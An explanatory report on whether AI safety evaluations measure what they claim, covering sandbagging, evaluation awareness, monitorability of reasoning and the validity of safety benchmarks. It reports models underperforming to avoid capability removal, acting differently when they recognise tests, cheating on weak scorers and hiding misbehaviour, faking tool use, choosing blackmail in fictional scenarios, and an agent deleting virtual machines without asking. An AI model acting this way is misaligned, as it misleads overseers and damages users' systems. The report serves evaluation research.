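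Sandbagging is much harder to detect, because a deliberate failure can look exactly like inability. Evaluators usually ask the model the same questions with and without a reason to fail. In one such test, GPT-5 underperformed to avoid having capabilities removed, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*.

Apollo later tested GPT-5.5 in a setting that indicated to the model that high scores might lead to the removal of its abilities or block its release. The model scored 100% in two versions of the test and 99.6% in a third, which gave it an incentive to score below 50%. It was the first OpenAI model not to sandbag on any of Apollo's tasks of this kind.

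But in 52% of the samples from the third test, GPT-5.5's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. In some samples, it explicitly described the scenario as a test of sandbagging or deception. Without the incentive, the figure was 0%. The incentive thus seems to have both given the model a reason to fail and revealed the test's purpose. GPT-5.5 may have answered correctly because it doesn't sandbag, or because it recognised the test.

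In the published figures, the model got 0.4% of the answers wrong overall, and 48% of the samples showed no clear awareness. Even if every wrong answer came from that 48%, the model's accuracy there was still 1 − 0.004/0.48, or about 99.2%. Visible awareness therefore cannot account for the good result. Awareness that the model did not write down, or that Apollo rated as less than moderate, could still account for it.

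The result is evidence that this incentive did not lower GPT-5.5's score in this test, but it is weaker evidence about tests of dangerous skills. GPT-5.5 got nearly everything right, so even slight underperformance would have shown up. An evaluator could easily miss underperformance on tasks that the model often fails anyway. Models could also underperform for other reasons. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report considers models that do so to improve their chances of release, to reduce monitoring or because people told them to, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

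### When a model recognises the test

Evaluators mostly measure evaluation awareness by looking for it in a model's written reasoning, and the rate depends heavily on the test. In two tests of whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage safety research, AISI found signs of it in 3.2% and 9% of samples. Apollo found it in 16% of the model's samples in its own tests, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo pointed out that the newer model may recognise tests less often, or may just write about it less.

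A model can also recognise a test without understanding its purpose. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in around 70% of samples.

OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It suggests treating a test where this happens much like one whose questions the model saw in training. Some cases are harmless. For example, if a test checks whether a model can write in capital letters, it hardly matters that the model also thinks about how its code will be graded. OpenAI has a language model rate how badly such reasoning undermines each result, but acknowledges that the rating cannot establish cause and effect.

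Changing only what a model knows about a test can show whether that knowledge distorts the result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one sentence to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

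The work took a couple of days, its author calls it very tentative, and the comparison uses a single task. Across a wider set of tasks designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scorer, and peralice has the impression that the two models exploit weak scorers about equally often. If so, the tasks designed as temptations make Fable 5.2 look more honest than it is.

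This possibility makes good results harder to interpret. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. This partly reassured METR, because it suggested OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says outsiders cannot settle this with a traditional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

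### Remedies and their limits

The most widely used remedy is to review transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did during a test. If a model cheats in 1% of runs, a reviewer who reads 50 random transcripts has a 60% chance of seeing no cheating, and needs to read about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%. CAISI therefore recommends using AI tools to search all the transcripts. METR flags runs both automatically and manually, then has several people check them. Its whole evaluation, about 1,000 runs per model, usually takes at least one to two weeks.

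Reviewers also need to see the model's reasoning. AISI found that monitors were much less reliable on GPT-5.6 Sol when they saw only its actions. Outsiders depend on the developer for full reasoning records, which AISI did not have for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Even full records may become less useful. When OpenAI instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to write its reasoning in a particular way, it succeeded in 1.3% of reasoning records of about 5,000 tokens, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Both rates are low, but a model with more control over its reasoning could hide more. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. One precaution is for developers not to penalise models for what they write in their reasoning, because penalties could teach them to conceal their intentions.

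**Repeated runs** make occasional cheating easier to catch. If a model cheats at random in 12% of runs, six runs of a task have a 54% chance of including at least one case. But repeating the same test does not help against a model that underperforms every time. It is more useful to repeat a test under different conditions, as Apollo did with its incentive and peralice did with the extra sentence.

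Test makers can also prevent some cheating. CAISI advises them to close loopholes, state the rules clearly in the task and standardise what agents may do. METR also thinks the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat. Clear rules make violations easier to identify, but AISI's results show that models sometimes break explicit ones. Cutting off the internet stops models from looking up answers and protects outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents targeting outsiders during an AISI test in July 2026. However, cutting off the internet may also remove tools that a real user or attacker would have, and so lower the score even when the model wouldn't have cheated.

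More realistic tasks give a model fewer clues that it is in a test. OpenAI starts from records of real use and has the new model continue them, while another model simulates the software tools' responses. When a judge model tried to pick the real record from each pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. OpenAI found almost no visible metagaming in these simulations, and far more in some of its artificial tests, especially those with impossible programming tasks.

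Records of ordinary use contain few of the rare, high-stakes situations that many safety claims are about, so evaluators still have to invent them. Outsiders can't easily repeat the method because the records are private. Anthropic also builds some test scenarios from internal transcripts, but it warns that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

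## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A benchmark can have correct answer keys, a working pipeline and no cheating by the tested model, and still not measure what its name suggests. A refusal test, for example, may reward a model that turns down every request, harmful or not. Construct validity is the degree to which a score gives evidence about the property the test's makers want to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Psychologists needed the idea because they can't observe a property such as personality directly, and evaluators can't observe harmlessness directly either.

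### The parts of construct validity

Content validity means that a test covers the full range of what it is meant to measure. A harmlessness test with questions only about weapons would miss fraud and self-harm. Convergent validity means that a test agrees with other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity means that it differs from tests of other properties. If a harmlessness test ranks models in the same order as a mathematics test, it may be measuring general ability. Predictive validity means that test results predict events outside the test, and showing this requires a different kind of evidence.

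The measurement theorist Michael Kane argued that researchers validate an interpretation or use of a score, not the test itself. They first write down the claim they want to make and the assumptions that connect the score to it, then check those assumptions. A rise in a refusal score may be good evidence that a new model refuses the requests on a fixed list more often than the old one, but poor evidence that a hospital can safely use the new model. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's approach to machine learning, points out that broader claims need more evidence.

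A stricter account, by Denny Borsboom and colleagues, requires that the property exists and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Safety benchmarks may not meet this requirement, because "harmlessness" could refer to several unrelated properties.

### How researchers build benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed benchmarks for language models from six leading conferences. The review started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then removed papers that did not fit, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

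Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the property they tested. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. "Harmlessness" is one of the paper's examples. Together, these figures imply that about 37% of the benchmarks had a contested definition, 22% had none, and only 41% had one that experts widely accept. (The paper later gives 47.8% as a share of all the benchmarks, which is too high.)

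Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar properties. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are somewhat rough, because when two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers benchmarks of all kinds, and only 8.1% were about alignment.

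*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks. It found that 170 (81%) test for known risks with preset triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards). Another 33 search for new forms of known risks, and only two could reveal risks that nobody had foreseen.

Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass and fail rates. On a pass-or-fail test, a model that writes ten insults gets the same score as one that gives ten recipes for poison. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

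A refusal rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple adjustment:

estimated frequency of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, these topics made up 0.05% and 5.93% of requests. Multiplying each topic's failure rate in the test by its share of real requests gives estimates for real use of 0.022 × 0.0005 = 0.000011 for self-harm and 0.152 × 0.0593 = 0.0090 for sexual content. The model failed to refuse sexual requests about seven times as often as self-harm requests in the test, but the estimate for real use is about 800 times as high. Yu and colleagues report 0.0012 for sexual content, apparently because they mistakenly used the share for violent extremism,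 but even that is about 100 times the figure for self-harm. These estimates don't account for severity, and one harmful answer about self-harm may matter more than many about sex.

### One name for several quantities

Safety benchmarks often use the same name for different measurements. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks and records how each one defines its metrics. Three of them report some form of "safety score". NESSiE's score measures whether a model withholds forbidden information, CASTLE's measures safety for particular users, with equal weights, and MedSafetyBench's is a weighted measure of medical safety. These scores are not comparable, so a model's scoring 90% on one and 80% on another does not show that it has become less safe.

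Some benchmarks contain harmful requests and count a refusal as a success, while OR-Bench contains harmless requests that look suspicious and counts a refusal as an error. Benchmarks also define "attack success rate" differently. Some count every successful jailbreak, others count each successful strategy once, and others take into account how harmful the answer was.

Solanke's examples show that some metrics share a name but differ in meaning. They don't show how common this is, and Solanke acknowledges that the catalogue does not yet include a systematic count.

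### Whether tests of the same property agree

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which were about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the property each was supposed to measure. After excluding eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, they calculated how similarly the rest ranked the models.

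Capability benchmarks for the same property, such as reasoning, generally agreed with one another, but safety benchmarks often did not. Among tests of refusal, of bias and of the ability to recognise unsafe content, many pairs had rank correlations near or below zero. Some of these tests may be faulty, or they may be sound tests of different things under the same name. Desai and colleagues say their method can't establish the cause, and they don't treat weak agreement as proof of poor construction.

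Agreement between benchmarks can also be misleading. Desai and colleagues measured how well a shared property and a shared scoring format each predicted the similarity between two benchmarks' rankings. Format had about twice the effect (0.275 against 0.138). When they classified formats only by whether a language model was the judge, sharing a property no longer predicted greater similarity. Two safety tests may therefore agree mainly because a language model grades both.

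BBQ, a popular bias test, shows how a benchmark can measure the wrong property. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report this score as their only bias result when they release a model, so a claim of reduced bias may reflect better reasoning instead.

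Some safety tests distinguish between properties as intended. Scores on refusal tests and over-refusal tests have a strong negative correlation, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A developer who publishes only refusal test scores can make an overcautious model look ideal.

### Whether a single benchmark measures a single property

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied Borsboom's stricter standard to HELM Safety, five benchmarks whose results Stanford averages into one score. Four of the five could plausibly measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of those four, models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, so the tests could hardly distinguish one model from another. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67% and enough variation to study.

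HarmBench mixes 199 direct requests for harmful help, 99 requests embedded in a longer scenario and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results of 81 models and tried to predict them from the rest. If refusal is one property, a single number for each model should predict the hidden results about as well as several numbers would. But the prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) was 0.322 for the best version with one number and 0.258 with a separate number for each type of request.

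Two models with the same HarmBench score can pose different risks. Suppose that, on the benchmark's 398 usable items, one model fails only on those involving copyrighted text, and another fails only on harmful requests embedded in a scenario. Both would score 75%. The first mainly creates a legal problem for its developer, while an attacker could get real help from the second by adding a story to each request.

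### Four agent-safety benchmarks

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks for agents, which can act as well as write. They found no evidence of agreement among the four resulting rankings. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement, was 0.10. It is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random rankings.

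In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could rely on the score from one of four benchmarks in place of another. They ran up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, using each benchmark's official code and scorer.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Models with usable results |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Decide whether records of other agents' actions are safe or unsafe | 21 |
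| InjecAgent | Ignore malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Refuse, or fail to complete, harmful tasks with several steps | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Resist hidden instructions while working in a simulated environment | 5 |

Too few models completed AgentDojo for a comparison. The other three benchmarks had 18 models in common and ranked them very differently. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, second to last on InjecAgent and last on R-Judge, where models were ranked by the share of safe records they correctly called safe. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano came first on InjecAgent and thirteenth on AgentHarm.

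Chance in the choice of items is unlikely to explain why the benchmarks rank models differently. When Wang and colleagues resampled the items, each benchmark's ranking stayed almost the same. The benchmarks are reliable, but they measure different behaviour. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent, which may have helped Llama 3.1 8B.

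Recognising danger in a record, resisting hidden instructions and refusing a harmful task are different abilities, and a model need not be equally good at all three. A developer is therefore wrong to treat a score on one of the four benchmarks as a measure of an agent's overall safety, but none of this makes the benchmarks themselves invalid.

### A trade-off that disappeared

Wang and colleagues found almost no rank correlation (+0.02) between R-Judge and AgentHarm scores across 18 models. Their first comparison covered only seven models and gave a correlation of −0.64, so models that were better at recognising safe behaviour appeared to be worse at refusing harmful tasks.

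If two rankings of n models are unrelated, the typical size of their correlation by chance is

1 / √(n − 1)

This is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. With seven models, a correlation must reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 95% level, so −0.64 was not strong evidence. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by drawing random groups of seven from their 18 models. A quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

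The larger sample does not show that the two scores are unrelated. If the 18 models were a random sample of independent models, the 95% interval around the estimate of +0.02 would run from about −0.45 to +0.48. But models from the same developer resemble one another, which adds to the uncertainty. Leaving out one developer at a time gave estimates from −0.22 to +0.39.

### Why always answering "unsafe" scores well

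R-Judge's main metric is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the unsafe records that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a program labels every record unsafe without reading it, and a share r of the records really is unsafe. The program catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. A share r of its verdicts is right, so its precision is r. Therefore

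F1 = 2 × r × 1 / (r + 1) = 2r / (1 + r)

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so r is 0.527 and the program's F1 is 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five showed some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records, more than any other model, but caught only about 55% of the unsafe ones. Its F1 was 0.702, barely above the program's.

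The baseline rises with the share of unsafe records. If 90% of the records were unsafe, the program would score 0.947. A reader can't tell whether an F1 score is good without knowing the share of unsafe records.

F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. Balanced accuracy does, because it averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records. A program that gives every record the same label gets 100% on one group and 0% on the other, for a score of 0.5. NESSiE has a similar safeguard for tests of behaviour. One of its metrics gives credit only if the model both withholds the forbidden information and provides the permitted information, so a model can't succeed by always refusing or always complying.

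### Safety scores that track capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) argues that many safety benchmarks largely measure general capability. If so, a developer could train a bigger model, see its safety scores rise and present this as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most between models. This combination, which served as the capability score, accounted for 71% of the variation. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, with safety scores arranged so that higher meant safer.

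| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating a user's opinion back | −0.67 |

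The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so by this measure ETHICS and TruthfulQA were hardly distinct from capability tests. More capable models did worse on the benchmarks in the lower half of the table. Ren and colleagues suggested that tests of what a model knows about ethics tend to correlate with capability and that tests of how it behaves may not, but they warned against relying on such distinctions without measuring the correlation.

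Across models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a general knowledge test, while a measure that isolates calibration had a correlation of 0.20. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by answering more questions correctly, even if its stated confidence becomes no more reliable.

The main reply is that some kinds of safety depend on capability. Ren and colleagues accept that a model that understands its instructions better will cause fewer accidents. A valid test of accidents should therefore correlate with capability. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) similarly describes some link between persuasion and capability as natural. It cites a large study with human participants in which the advantage of larger models mostly disappeared after researchers accounted for basic competence, such as staying on topic. Removing capability from such a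 score could remove part of what the score is meant to measure.

Kane's principle settles much of this dispute, because the two sides are defending different claims. A developer's claim that a new model causes fewer accidents than the last one can be true even if the improvement came from general capability. But to claim that its safety research made the difference, the developer needs to compare models of similar capability.

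Capability can also make a model more dangerous. Yu and colleagues note that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, because only GPT-5 could help design a weapon. A high correlation with capability is therefore a reason to examine a benchmark more closely, but not enough to reject it. A low correlation doesn't show that the benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

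### What the 2026 data add

Newer models show the same mixed pattern. Desai and colleagues found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability was strongly negative. Their main findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

Wang and colleagues measured capability as the average of two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA Diamond. On R-Judge, scores calculated from the same answers correlated strongly or only weakly with capability, depending on the metric. The correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe.

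Wang and colleagues also compared capability with behaviour in three other tests. More capable models did better at customer service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they were more likely to choose blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios (−0.44 between capability and safe behaviour). Capability had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks (0.08). When the team expanded the sample from 21 models to about 40, the correlation for the fictional scenarios changed to −0.16 and the one for jailbreaks to 0.34, though both changes could be due to chance.

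The best evidence of convergent validity came from AgentHarm. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models, though the 95% interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so their scores should agree, and the result supports using AgentHarm for claims about that behaviour. It doesn't support broader claims about safety, because the adjusted correlation between AgentHarm scores and avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13.

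None of the three safety scores correlated significantly with success at customer service once capability was taken into account. The sample of 18 models was too small to conclude from this that the scores measure something separate from competence. The analysis had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was at least 0.62, and about a 35% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4. By the usual approximation, raising the latter chance to 80% would take about 50 independent models. Wang and colleagues also planned each stage after seeing earlier results, and they describe all their analyses as exploratory.

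A more direct way to separate safety from capability is to compare two versions of the same model. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) did this using eight Norwegian scenarios on safety and law. One version of each model had its normal safeguards, and the other had been altered to stop refusing requests but kept similar abilities. When suitable models asked the questions and judged the answers, a random run of the unaltered version outscored a random run of the altered one at least 89% of the time.

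A safety score that fails this check is of little use for comparing models. Passing is only a first step, because the altered models are an extreme case and ordinary models usually differ less. Gautam and colleagues say that the check does not establish construct validity. A Norwegian public agency that wanted to use the test would still have to show that the test's eight scenarios represent the situations in which a model could harm the people the agency serves.

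## Whether test results predict what happens outside the test

Predictive validity is how well test results predict events outside the test, such as how often a model misbehaves with real users or whether it helps someone do something dangerous. A benchmark can measure the right property and still predict badly, because real use differs from the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this difference an "evaluation gap" and concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour.

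### From a score to a risk claim

Basing a claim about risk on a test score requires three inferences. The first is from test items to real tasks, since a software project may reject code that passes a benchmark's tests. The second is from the model to the deployed system, which adds a harness, safeguards and users who do things the test's makers did not expect. The third is from capability to harm, since harm also depends on who tries to misuse the system and what stops them.

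*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets three conditions for using a test to infer how a system will behave in use. The test must be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance, its inputs must represent those the system will receive in use, and good results must carry over to inputs that are not in the test. Models often don't meet the last condition. For example, researchers have bypassed models' safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

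Safety scores also depend on the format of the questions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and that changing the format could reverse the ranking of models. Few users give a chatbot multiple-choice questions, so the open-ended result is probably the better guide to real use.

For misuse, a simple formula shows what the step from capability to harm requires:

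added harm = attempts × (p₁ − p₀) × damage per success

Here p₁ is an attacker's chance of success with the model, and p₀ is the chance without it. A capability test gives some evidence about p₁ but none about the number of attempts or the damage. It gives evidence about p₀ only if people without the model try the same task.

Developers often use judgement to predict from test results what a model will do outside the test. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic wrote that its model had been willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases actively hidden what they did. Anthropic still judged the overall risk to be very low, a conclusion that doesn't follow from any test score alone, and listed monitoring and security controls among the protections.

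### Code that passes the tests but fails review

SWE-bench Verified relies on automated tests alone, but in a real project a maintainer (a programmer who decides which changes to accept) also reviews the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Of these repairs, 265 had passed the automated tests.

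The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs. The projects had accepted all 47 at the time, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. On average, the models' pass rate on the automated tests was 34.9 percentage points above the raw acceptance rate and 24.2 points above the adjusted one. These two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 57.6% of tasks, while maintainers would have accepted their work on about 22.7%, or 33.4% after the adjustment.

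The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on 47 repairs. The Wilson interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large across that range.

Maintainers rejected some repairs for poor style or ignoring the project's standards. Others broke different parts of the code or did not fix the reported problem, so the automated tests had missed real faults.

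METR assumed that maintainers would reject every repair that failed the automated tests. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark gives some reason to doubt this, because it found many tests that reject correct work. If maintainers would have accepted such repairs, the true gap is smaller. But a review of 31 failed repairs, covering 27 problems, found a wrongly rejected repair for only one problem.

The study is strong evidence that a score of 60% does not mean a model can resolve 60% of a project's real problems. It does not show that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their code after a review. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the style faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

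If the gap between pass rates and acceptance rates were constant, claims about progress would still be roughly accurate. METR found that acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than pass rates, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the benchmark exaggerates the speed of progress.

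### Forecasts and behaviour after release

Developers can check their safety tests against records of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for several of OpenAI's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. As in OpenAI's more realistic tests of metagaming, each new model continued records of real use. It wrote the next reply in ChatGPT conversations with an older model, and another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The rate of each kind was the forecast. After the release, the same grader measured the rates in real conversations with the new model.

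The team compared this simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered nine categories of forbidden content in three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). The simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 20 of 27 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 16. Of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 and the difficult prompts were right in 7.

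Three of the five cases where the methods differ concern extremism. No model failed any of the difficult prompts on that topic, so the test predicted no change, which was counted as wrong each time. A test that every model passes is useless for predicting changes. But without extremism, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 correct predictions out of 10 against 7, which could easily be luck.

Forecasts of the actual rates ranged from exact to badly wrong. The table gives examples per 100,000 replies.

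| Behaviour and new model | Real rate, previous model | Forecast, new model | Real rate, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate, GPT-5.4 | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance, GPT-5.4 | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 37.8 | 88.7 |

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

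Developers could instead forecast, with much less work, that every rate will stay the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer does not know in advance which categories those will be.

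The team also improved the simulation and revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model came out, though before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts did not significantly beat either the difficult prompts or the assumption of no change. The same grader labelled both the simulated and the real replies, so any misbehaviour it cannot recognise is missing from both the forecast and the outcome.

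Behaviour this rare is hard to find in small tests. At the real rate of calculator hacking, a random sample of 1,000 replies would contain no cases 70% of the time, and an evaluator would need about 8,500 replies for a 95% chance of seeing one. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million conversations. OpenAI considers traditional tests aimed at a particular danger better than simulation for rare but severe risks.

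OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains forecasts of the same kind. For example, it predicts that forbidden sexual content will rise from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its simulation too much, so those forecasts provide no evidence about whether test results predict what happens outside the test.

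OpenAI had more success with coding agents that its own staff use. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Monitoring of real internal use found increases of similar size. In one case, a user allowed the model to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. The agreement between simulation and monitoring is encouraging, but some of the simulated conversations came from staff use of a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulation was not purely a forecast from an older model's data.

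*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether outsiders could make such forecasts by replacing the private records with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts for OpenAI's models were wrong by a factor of about three on average. For six kinds of misbehaviour linked to tool use, such as lying about having used a tool, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Old chatbot conversations are therefore a usable substitute for private records when forecasting behaviour in ordinary chat, but a poor one when forecasting the behaviour of agents.

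### Expert-level answers and novices in a laboratory

Leading models have outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which has raised fears that they could help a novice make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) used a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to test whether models give novices practical help.

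The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

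The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's 6.6% rate, that interval is compatible with a success rate between 1.6% and 17% for AI users.

Nine successes are too few to show much, so Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

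Hong and colleagues had designed the trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, much higher than the rates they observed. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12.0% without AI and 27.0% with it. Those predictions were far too high, but the 2.25-fold increase they imply lies within both of the intervals above.

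The trial therefore neither refutes the benchmarks nor confirms that high scores mean substantial help for novices. A benchmark tests whether a model can answer questions that experts wrote, while the trial tested whether a novice with a model can do the work by hand. A novice may not know what to ask, or may miss a wrong answer. In the AI group, 40% of participants never showed a model an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Part of the problem was the models themselves, which often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials.

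Unlike benchmarks, the trial measured both p₁ and p₀ in the formula for added harm, but only for beginners using ordinary chatbots. It also left out getting the materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

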